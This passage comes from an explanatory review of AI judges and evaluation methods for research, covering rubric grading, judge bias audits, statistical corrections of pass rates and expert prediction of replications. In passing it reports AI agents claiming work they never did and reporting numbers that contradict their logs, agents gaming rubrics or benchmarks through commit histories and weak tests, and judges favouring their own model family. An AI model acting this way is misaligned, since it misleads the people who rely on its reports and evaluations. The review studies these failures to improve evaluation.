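| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | $66 |

Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 12 hours of grading per paper, or $1,200 at $100 an hour. They chose o3-mini as the judge because it was nearly as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. It still disagreed with the human graders on about one in six rubric leaves.

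The judge's F1 was 0.94 on result leaves and 0.82 on execution leaves, but only 0.72 on code leaves, where agents earned most of their points. A cheaper version of the test, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only code leaves and costs about $10 per paper to grade. Other researchers have adopted it. For example, *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reused the rubrics and the o3-mini judge. However, o1's scores on Code-Dev had a correlation of only 0.48 with its scores on the full test.

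Errors on individual leaves can also shift the total. Suppose an attempt meets 20% of its leaves, all equally weighted, and the judge misgrades 17% of both the met and the unmet leaves. The attempt would score about 30% (0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17) instead of 20%. The judge's error rate on unmet leaves must be lower than 17% for very poor attempts, because those by o3-mini scored only 5.1% on code leaves. A formula can correct the score if both error rates have been measured on similar work.

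JudgeEval covers only five papers and uses its human grades as the correct answers, so it doesn't measure how often two experts would disagree. Starace and colleagues also leave for future work how the judge would handle submissions designed to fool it.

### What a rubric gains and loses

A rubric lets experts give their judgement once and testers use it many times. The papers' authors helped write 20 rubrics, and Starace and colleagues then graded 646 runs without asking those authors to read any. Anyone who doubts a score can also find the leaf responsible and check it, which is much harder with a single score such as 6 out of 10 for "quality".

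However, an agent gets credit only for what the rubric lists. An agent that found a better method than the paper's would get no credit for the improvement. If the published result was wrong, a careful agent that got the right answer would fail the leaf that checks for that result.

An agent can also satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its intent, for example by writing a plausible function that the script never calls. The agent would get credit for the code leaf but should fail the matching execution leaf, which is a good reason to have both. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes.

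A mistake in the rubric, unlike a careless grade, affects every attempt. Even without mistakes, scores depend heavily on what the rubric includes and how it weights each item. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid.

### RAND's test of simpler grading

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways for a model to apply a rubric. In the simplest, the model reads the whole rubric and the whole response and gives one score. In two others, the model grades criteria separately and software combines the results.

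They tested these methods on four sets of expert-graded work: school essays, answers about biological techniques, responses to harmful requests, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score as a share of the scale, so lower is better. On the essays, which experts scored from 1 to 6, a distance of 0.134 is about two-thirds of a point.

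| Work graded | Whole rubric at once | Separate criteria | Non-expert people |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.159 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.187 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | not tested |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | not tested |

Grading one rubric item at a time never helped GPT-4.1, but it helped some weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Starace and colleagues had similarly expected more reliable judges to need less finely divided rubrics. When they merged everything below the third level of one PaperBench tree, grading cost a tenth as much and was only slightly worse, though they also saw cases where merging worked badly.

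RAND's result is not a strong argument against PaperBench's trees. For the essays and the harmful requests, a model had divided the rubric into criteria, and Dev and colleagues had tuned the weights on artificial examples. PaperBench's criteria came from people who knew the papers. Its judge also reads far more, about 50 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, because it rereads the paper and the files for every leaf.

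The non-experts were three administrative assistants, who graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants, who each graded all 48 biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers. Only the essay difference was statistically significant. They call the study a small, preliminary pilot and calculate that the essay sample could reliably detect only differences of at least 3.5 points.

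The difference in cost is much clearer. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in ten seconds for $0.19, while a person took five hours and cost $300. At crowd-work rates, people would still cost hundreds of times more. But checking whether the model grades well requires paying experts for a set of reference grades. The pilot also included no specialists, who are the realistic alternative to an AI judge for research papers.

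### Newer judges and harder criteria

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues tested much newer judges. They collected 2,458 cases, each pairing one yes/no criterion with either a research report by an AI system or the record of a coding agent's work. Two groups of annotators independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808). The team rechecked the rest.

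| Judge | Balanced accuracy, research reports | Balanced accuracy, coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models were about as accurate as trained annotators, even though the comparison favours the annotators, whose own labels helped determine the correct answers. However, Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. About 6% of the original criteria were too ambiguous or impossible to verify. One of the two groups consisted of professionals whom the team had hired for their accuracy in a trial round of labelling. The result therefore applies to criteria that a careful outsider can check, which excludes many questions about research.

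Some of the criteria came from *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a collection of more than 2,500 criteria that experts wrote for research reports. *ResearchRubrics* had tested three AI judges against nine expert annotators on 303 responses. *Idea2Plan* (2025), which grades research plans with yes/no questions, also assessed its judge separately.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for research that nobody has done yet. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a successful follow-up must meet. Claude Opus 5 drafted rubrics from these conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts. Each rubric covers both the scientific conditions and integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper match the logs. Unlike in PaperBench, the agents know all the conditions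 in advance.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. Of these papers, 114 failed on integrity, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. A reviewer who saw only the paper would have had little chance of noticing either problem.

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents. Only three agents passed the integrity check on any paper: Astra on 11 of 15, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. Astra may have been the most honest, but a judge biased towards itself and other models from the same company would be expected to produce the same order. Grading the same papers with another company's model could test for this bias. Lee and colleagues did analyse how reliable and consistent Astra was, and averaged four gradings of each criterion.

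Requiring a paper to meet every criterion also makes the judge's errors matter more. In PaperBench, one wrong grade changes the score a little, but here it can fail the whole paper. If the judge correctly passed each met criterion 95% of the time, with independent errors, a paper that met all 30 criteria in a rubric would pass only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). Lee and colleagues therefore also report a looser standard that requires only 90% of the criteria.

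### Tests that grade wrongly

Software tests avoid the judge's errors but can contain their own. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. Three software engineers checked each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so working solutions that used a different name failed. In another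 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the full set. If they were impossible and all the others were sound, the highest score a model could legitimately reach would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

Some models passed faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it had learned during training about a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. Its training data probably included the project's later code or release notes.

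OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and engineers in a separate review identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found that between 15% and 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That range is lower partly because OpenAI's figure also includes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

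The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those percentage points must come from broken tasks. Some models had found the answers in the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In other cases, the tests checked too little and passed incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find many such tests, because it covered only tasks that a model had often failed.

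## An audit of 21 AI judges, and how to correct a judge's error

Developers can partly correct for a judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the mistakes of 21 AI judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026. In each task the judge read two answers and picked the better one. The tasks came from three public collections:

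- **MT-Bench** has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers. Human experts had chosen the better answer or called a tie.
- **JudgeBench** has 350 pairs, many on mathematics and coding, with labels for which answer is correct.
- **RewardBench** has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

These are general tasks, and none of them involves reviewing a research paper.

### Agreement, consistency and bias

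Norman and colleagues ran three protocols. They measured agreement by comparing each judge's single verdict on a pair with the human label. They measured consistency by having most of the judges repeat the MT-Bench and JudgeBench tasks three to five times with the same settings. They tested for bias by showing the judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders and checking whether the verdicts depended on the order or on the length of the answers.

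Swapping the order of two answers helps show whether a judge prefers an answer or a position. If a judge picks X over Y when X comes first, and still picks X when Y comes first, it probably prefers X. If it switches to Y, it was responding to the position. RewardBench's standard software puts every preferred answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions to prevent this.

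### How far agreement falls

The table shows raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, for six of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench, raw | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, raw | JudgeBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 |
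| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 | 67% | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 65% | 0.29 |

Across the 21 judges, kappa averaged 39 points below raw agreement on MT-Bench, 24 points below on JudgeBench and 10 points below on RewardBench.

Chance can explain only part of the MT-Bench gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. If a judge has three options and would match the human label a third of the time by chance, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, not 0.48. Ties probably account for much of the rest, because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose people call a quarter of the pairs ties, and a judge never calls a tie but matches people on 85% of the other pairs. Its agreement over all pairs is 64%, chance agreement is 37.5%, and kappa is 0.42. So the low kappas on MT-Bench may partly reflect how judges handle ties, and are weaker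 evidence of poor judgement than they seem.

On the other two collections, the gap between accuracy and kappa mostly reflects the judges' error rate. With two equally common options, chance agreement is 50% and kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so the gap equals the share of wrong verdicts. The judges were right about 79% of the time on JudgeBench and 91% on RewardBench, which would produce gaps of 21 and 9 points. Kappa is still the better figure to report because it corrects for chance, whereas 65% accuracy can sound respectable even though guessing gets 50%.

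A judge's rank also depended heavily on the collection. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Its fifth place meant little, since all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lay between 0.38 and 0.51 and adjacent judges differed by 0.006 on average. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were near the top on all three collections.

### Repeatable verdicts that depend on position

Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs, where 1 means identical verdicts. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%.

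| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdict changed after a swap, MT-Bench | Verdict changed after a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.99 | 19.2 points | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 12.5 points | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 8.3 points | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.95 | 5.7 points | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.89 | 2.0 points | 18.1% | 15.6% |
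| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.4 points | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of any judge but also the largest position bias. Someone who tested it only by repeating the same question would have judged it excellent. Average position bias can also mislead. MiniMax M2.7's average was close to zero, but its verdict changed in 18% of swaps, so the changes must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out. Some of the changes were probably random, since the model was also less repeatable than the others.

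Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses an AI judge report kappa, swap the order of the answers, repeat each verdict at least three times and test the judge on at least two different collections. For highly repeatable judges, they also recommend position bias below 10 points. That limit is lenient, because a judge could still pick the first answer 59% of the time.

The length of the answers hardly mattered. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions and warn against generalising from this result. It may not hold for reviews of papers, where an AI review can be several times as long as a human one.

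The exact numbers shouldn't be applied to research papers, because they changed so much between collections of fairly ordinary questions. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' reasoning, which a serious reviewing system would leave on. Swapping the order is probably also necessary for any judge that compares two reviews, drafts or reports. A judge that scores one paper at a time has no order to swap, but giving the same score each time is equally poor evidence that the score is right.

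### Correcting a pass rate

Sensitivity is the share of good papers that a judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad papers that it fails. The papers it passes are a mixture of good ones it recognised and bad ones it missed:

observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that statisticians have used for medical screening tests since 1978:

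corrected rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 50% of a batch, the corrected rate is (0.5 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. As a check, if 43 of 100 papers are good, the judge passes about 39 of them and about 11 of the 57 bad ones, for a total of 50.

With these error rates, the raw pass rate makes a system look better than it is if fewer than two-thirds of its papers are good, and worse than it is if more than two-thirds are.

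A developer can use the correction to find how many papers in the batch should pass, but not which ones, so the 11 bad papers are still among the 50 that passed.

The denominator also magnifies any uncertainty. For a judge that passes good and bad papers equally often, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. At its 2025 error rates, The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.48, so the denominator is 0.31. If it passed 60% of a batch, the corrected rate would be 26%. If it passed 65%, the corrected rate would be 42%, so a 5-point change in the observed rate would change the corrected rate by 16 points.

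### What the error rates cost in precision

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Testers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of work that both experts and the judge have graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

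[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/b + t² × s(1 − s)/g] / (s + c − 1)²

where p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of papers the judge graded, t is the corrected rate, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. The calibration set contains g good and b bad papers.

Suppose the judge in the example graded 1,000 papers, and the calibration set has 43 good papers and 57 bad ones. The corrected rate is then 43% plus or minus 11 points, or 32% to 54%. A naive interval around the raw pass rate would run from 47% to 53%, which looks much more precise but doesn't include the right answer. Even an unlimited number of AI verdicts would only shrink the margin to 10 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 expert grades.

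Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true rates. The naive intervals almost never contained the true rate unless it was close to the rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. In the example, uncertainty about specificity contributes more than twice as much as uncertainty about sensitivity. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a small pilot, with about ten papers of each kind, to find out whether experts should spend further time on good papers or bad ones.

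### Calibrating on similar work

The interval accounts for chance in which calibration papers were picked, but not for calibration papers that differ in kind from the new batch. Suppose the testers measured the specificity of 0.8 on ordinary conference submissions, but the new batch is AI-written papers whose mistakes are harder to spot, so the true specificity is 0.6. The corrected rate should then be (0.5 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 20%, instead of 43%. That is well outside the interval of 32% to 54%, and the testers could not detect the problem from the judge's verdicts. A difference this large is realistic, given how much worse *Beyond Imitation*'s reviewer did on real errors than on planted ones.

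The good papers in the calibration set need to be as easy to recognise as those in the new batch, and the bad papers as hard to catch, but the share of good papers can differ. Testers can therefore reuse the set on batches of varying quality, provided the papers are otherwise similar.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends checking whether a judge's error rates differ between AI systems before using one calibration to compare them. If one system writes more persuasively, the judge may miss more of its mistakes. When two systems are nearly tied, even a small bias left after calibration can put the wrong one ahead.

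### Prediction-powered inference

If the experts can grade a random sample of the batch itself, they can estimate the judge's average bias directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method. The AI verdicts on a large set give a precise but possibly biased average, and the expert grades on a small set show how far the average is off:

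estimate = average AI verdict on the large set + average of (expert grade − AI verdict) on the small set

In the example, the judge passes 50% of the 1,000 papers. On 100 others from the same batch, it passes 50 and the experts pass 43. The average difference, expert minus judge, is −0.07, so the estimated pass rate is 0.50 − 0.07 = 0.43, or 43%. The same formula works for scores from 1 to 10.

The method is valid however bad the judge is, because the expert sample measures the judge's bias. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise. In the original version, the estimate could even be less precise than one based on the expert grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight that reduces the influence of the AI verdicts when they are uninformative. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the AI verdicts must be independent of the expert sample. If developers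 had tuned the judge's instructions on those 100 papers, the judge would do unusually well on them, and the correction would be too small.

Here are four estimates for the example, with margins worked out from the variance formulas:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw AI pass rate | 50% | ± 3 points, around the wrong value |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 43% | ± 11 points |
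| The 100 expert grades alone | 43% | ± 10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 43% | ± 7 points |

The correction with sensitivity and specificity does slightly worse than ignoring the AI judge and averaging the 100 expert grades, because it uses the grades only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the share of good papers directly. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to beat averaging the same number of expert grades, even with unlimited AI verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier collection.

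Prediction-powered inference fails if the expert sample comes from a batch with a different share of good papers. Suppose 70% of an older batch was good. The judge would have passed 69% of it, so its average bias would appear to be only 1 point, and the estimate for the new batch would be 51%. The formula with sensitivity and specificity would still give 43%. That formula is therefore better when testers have to reuse old expert grades, while prediction-powered inference is better when experts can grade a random sample of the new batch.

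### Why the saving is at most half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many AI verdicts are available. A developer who would have needed 100 expert labels still needs at least 50.

The saving depends on the correlation between the AI verdicts and the true grades. With unlimited AI verdicts and the best weight,

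expert labels needed = labels needed without AI × (1 − correlation²)

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives nearly the same rule for planning studies. In the 1,000-paper example, the squared correlation is 0.48, so the judge would save at most 48% of the expert grades. Dorner and colleagues show that the squared correlation can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model.

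Suppose, for example, that a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts on those answers are also right 90 times. In the most favourable case, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 correct ones, so half of its 20 rejections are mistaken. An expert still has to find out how many of the rejections are justified, because collecting more AI verdicts wouldn't show this. The squared correlation is 0.44, so the saving is 44%. As the model improves, its failures become rarer, and the judge has to become more accurate or a larger share of its rejections will be mistaken.

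The proof assumes pass/fail grades and correct expert labels from a random sample, and it covers only methods that give an unbiased estimate of the average. Dorner and colleagues have a slightly weaker result for judges that score on a continuous scale. In their experiments on general knowledge questions and MT-Bench, using a judge rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half, and did so only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones.

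Dorner and colleagues also show that uncorrected verdicts can reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might grade answers to 100 yes/no questions by comparing them with its own, of which 80 are correct. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the 80 and 10 more. The judge marks only the extra correct answers wrong, because they differ from its own, so A scores 95 and B scores 90 even though B answered more questions correctly.

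For research, the limit applies most clearly when a model judges papers by another model that is as good or better. It may not apply where checking is much easier than doing. For example, a judge that can run a proof checker may be far more accurate at verifying proofs than any model is at finding them. Even where the limit applies, halving the number of expert grades can save a lot of time. PaperBench's developers estimated that an expert needs 12 hours to grade a paper, so needing 50 grades instead of 100 would save 600 hours.

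### One model for the grader and the result

The correction formulas treat the judge's errors as a nuisance to remove. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, estimate them together with the research result. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their example follows an imaginary researcher, Florence, who wants to know which of two language models, A and B, answers open-ended questions better. Each model answers 50 questions. Florence and an AI judge both grade all 100 answers from 1 to 10, and she fits the equation

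underlying score = overall level + grader effect × (+1 for the AI judge, −1 for Florence) + model effect × (+1 for A, −1 for B)

The underlying score is continuous. Estimated cutpoints divide it into the ten grades, so the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 8 to 9. The fit is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, along with their probabilities. In the simulated data, the grader effect is negative and the model effect positive, and neither range includes zero. Florence concludes that the AI judge is stricter than she is and that model A is better.

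This equation assumes that the AI judge is equally strict with both models. Suppose Florence gave both models an average of 6, while the AI judge gave A a 7 and B a 5. Both graders would average 6, so they would look equally strict. A's average across the two graders would be one point higher than B's, although Florence saw no difference. Dubois and colleagues therefore add a separate effect for each combination of grader and model. Florence brings in another AI judge, related to model B, and finds signs that each AI judge favours the model from its own family. The ranges partly overlap, so she would need more data to be sure.

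The equation can also explain why graders disagree. In another simulation, the graders mostly agree about which answers are better but differ in strictness, and Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, meaning worse agreement than chance. Alpha rises substantially when Florence removes each grader's average strictness, and shifting the AI judge's scores could fix most of the disagreement. At Agents4Science, Gemini was far more generous than GPT-5, but the models also ranked the papers differently, so such a shift would have removed only some of their disagreement.

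All of Florence's data are simulated, so the example shows how the analysis works but not how real judges behave. The analysis also can't detect a bias that Florence shares with the AI judge. If both gave higher grades to confident answers, the equation would count confidence as quality. Researchers who suspect a particular bias can add a term for it, as Dubois and colleagues do for length. But they would still need a reference other than Florence's grades to know whether longer answers deserve the higher scores.

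### When the experts disagree

All of these corrections treat the experts' grades as correct, which is harder to defend when experts disagree. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Alien Space of Science*, when they tested a system that proposes unusual research ideas. An automated pipeline ran small experiments on the ideas and wrote reports, and GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs. To check GPT-5.5's verdicts, Artiles and colleagues recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each person compared one pair, and five people judged each of ten pairs.

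GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that it matches expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

That may be true, but any judge that follows the consensus will score well on this comparison. Suppose that for every pair, 70% of experts prefer one report and 30% prefer the other. Two random experts agree when both vote with the majority or both vote against it, so they agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, as in the study. A judge that always picks the more popular report agrees with 70% of individual votes. GPT-5.5's 68% is close to that maximum, so it seems to predict well what most such experts would prefer. Its eight matches out of ten are also consistent with this, because a majority of five experts would differ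 from the wider majority about 16% of the time.

High agreement with experts doesn't show that the AI judge picked the better report. The judge would get the same high agreement if it and most experts preferred a well-written report with a broken experiment. The low agreement among experts makes the judge look better by comparison, but it also makes their opinions a weaker reference standard, because many of them may have been guessing or valued different things.

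The sample is also small. The 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%, so the judge's lead could be due to chance. The result may not hold for other kinds of work. In the comparison of literature reviews, experts agreed with each other far more often than with the AI judge.

Artiles and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to rank their own system's reports against those based on ideas from other models, and their system ranked slightly higher. This is reasonable evidence that experts would tend to like its reports, but someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out whether the reports were correct.

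## Structured expert judgement tested by replication: repliCATS

Another team can test whether a published result holds by repeating the study with new data. The outcome of such a replication doesn't depend on what anyone thought of the paper, so it is a better reference standard than expert opinion. But replications are slow and expensive, so researchers have asked experts to predict their outcomes. The repliCATS project (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science) at the University of Melbourne has groups of experts make these predictions by a fixed procedure, a method called structured elicitation.

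### How panels go wrong

Suppose five experts meet to decide whether a psychology result would replicate. The most senior speaks first and says it looks solid. Two others had doubts, but they start from her opinion and adjust it only slightly. The group agrees on "probably", and nobody discovers that one member means 55% and another 90%. If someone holds out, the rest may give in because they are tired.

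Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, describe how repliCATS tries to prevent this. A group usually has four to seven members and a facilitator, and follows four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each member reads the paper alone and estimates the probability that a particular claim in it would replicate. The estimate consists of a lower bound, an upper bound and a best guess, with reasons.
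2. **Discuss.** The members see each other's numbers and reasons, and question them.
3. **Estimate.** Each member privately gives a second set of numbers. Nobody has to agree with anyone else.
4. **Aggregate.** A formula combines the second estimates into one probability.

Because the first estimate is private, members can't copy it from a colleague. The bounds show how confident each member is and should also prompt them to think of reasons they might be wrong, though Fraser and colleagues cite some evidence against this. Members also answer separate questions, such as how clear and how plausible the paper is, so that a dislike of the writing is less likely to affect the estimate. A persuasive member can still sway the others during the discussion.

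### Five experts and one claim

Suppose a paper claims that people who write down their goals exercise more. Four of the five experts find this believable. The fifth, D, points out in the discussion that the study had only 40 participants and a p-value just under 0.05.

| Expert | First estimate (bounds) | Second estimate (bounds) | Weight in second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% (50–90) | 45% (35–55) | 2 |
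| B | 65% (45–85) | 40% (20–60) | 1 |
| C | 80% (70–90) | 60% (40–80) | 1 |
| D | 25% (15–35) | 20% (10–30) | 2 |
| E | 60% (40–80) | 45% (25–65) | 1 |

The mean of the best guesses falls from 60% to 42%, so the group now expects the replication to fail. A weighted mean can give more influence to people who seem better informed. Here a guess with an interval of 20 points counts twice as much as one with an interval of 40, which gives (2 × 45 + 40 + 60 + 2 × 20 + 45) / 7, or 39%.

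The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. If the replication fails, the first mean scores 0.36, the second mean 0.18 and the weighted mean 0.15. If it succeeds, the order reverses, with scores of 0.16, 0.34 and 0.37. Discussion therefore helps only if the arguments that persuade people are usually right, and this weighting helps only if confident people usually know more. Other formulas give more weight to people who offer a wider range of reasons or who are willing to change their minds. The project's public dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes results from 38 formulas.

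### The test on 25 claims

In 2019, at a conference on improving psychological science, five groups of five people assessed the same 25 claims from earlier replication projects. Fraser and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was above 50% for a claim that had replicated or below 50% for one that hadn't. With all the judgements combined, accuracy was 84% and the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the probabilities rank claims that replicated above those that didn't, was 0.94.

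The 84% accuracy represents 21 of 25 claims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 94%. Earlier surveys and prediction markets were 61% to 86% accurate on other sets of claims, so the test can't show that repliCATS is better. The conditions were also favourable, because most participants were psychologists judging psychology papers, and the outcomes were already public, so some participants probably knew the answers. Fraser and colleagues advise caution for both reasons.

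*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, the full report of this test, concludes that learning from the rest of the group made predictions more accurate. But part of any improvement between the two rounds could come from spending longer thinking about the paper being assessed. A comparison group that reconsidered its estimates without discussion would show how much.

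### Three thousand claims and 37 replications

The larger test was part of Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Between 2019 and 2020, 550 people used the repliCATS platform to assess 3,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. A second team, Replication Markets, ran surveys and prediction markets on the same claims. In these markets, participants trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the price serves as the estimated probability that it will.

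Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, compared both sets of forecasts with the outcomes of 37 replications. They give a median and a range for each measure:

| | repliCATS | Replication Markets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% (59–78%) | 73% (68–76%) |
| AUC | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) |

With 37 replications, the difference in accuracy amounts to about two claims, and the two methods had the same AUC. The 95% confidence interval around 68% is about 51% to 80%, so the result is only just distinguishable from a coin toss. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports success rates of 76% and 78%, but these are for the best-performing metrics. Choosing the best of many metrics after the outcomes are known makes a method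 look more accurate than it is likely to be on new claims.

repliCATS's AUC was much lower than the 0.94 of the first test. Participants in the SCORE test had less chance of already knowing the outcomes, and the claims came from many fields. repliCATS also couldn't recruit enough people to have several groups assess each claim, whereas the 84% came from combining five groups. The SCORE figures are a better guide to what one group can do with an unfamiliar paper.

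### Automated predictions

DARPA wanted to build software that could make such predictions, with the human forecasts as a benchmark. Three teams built AI systems, one of which used a prediction market of trading bots. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that the systems' scores matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well, but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The teams had designed the systems to predict what experts would say. Since the experts were wrong about 30% of the time, a system could imitate them fairly well and still learn little about which results replicate.

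The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated much of SCORE, then ran a public competition, the Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams submitted a probability for each claim without knowing the outcome. Giving every claim 50% produces a Brier score of 0.25, so a useful system has to score lower. According to Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the three rounds went as follows:

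| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the highest-rated fifth minus that of the lowest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | about 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

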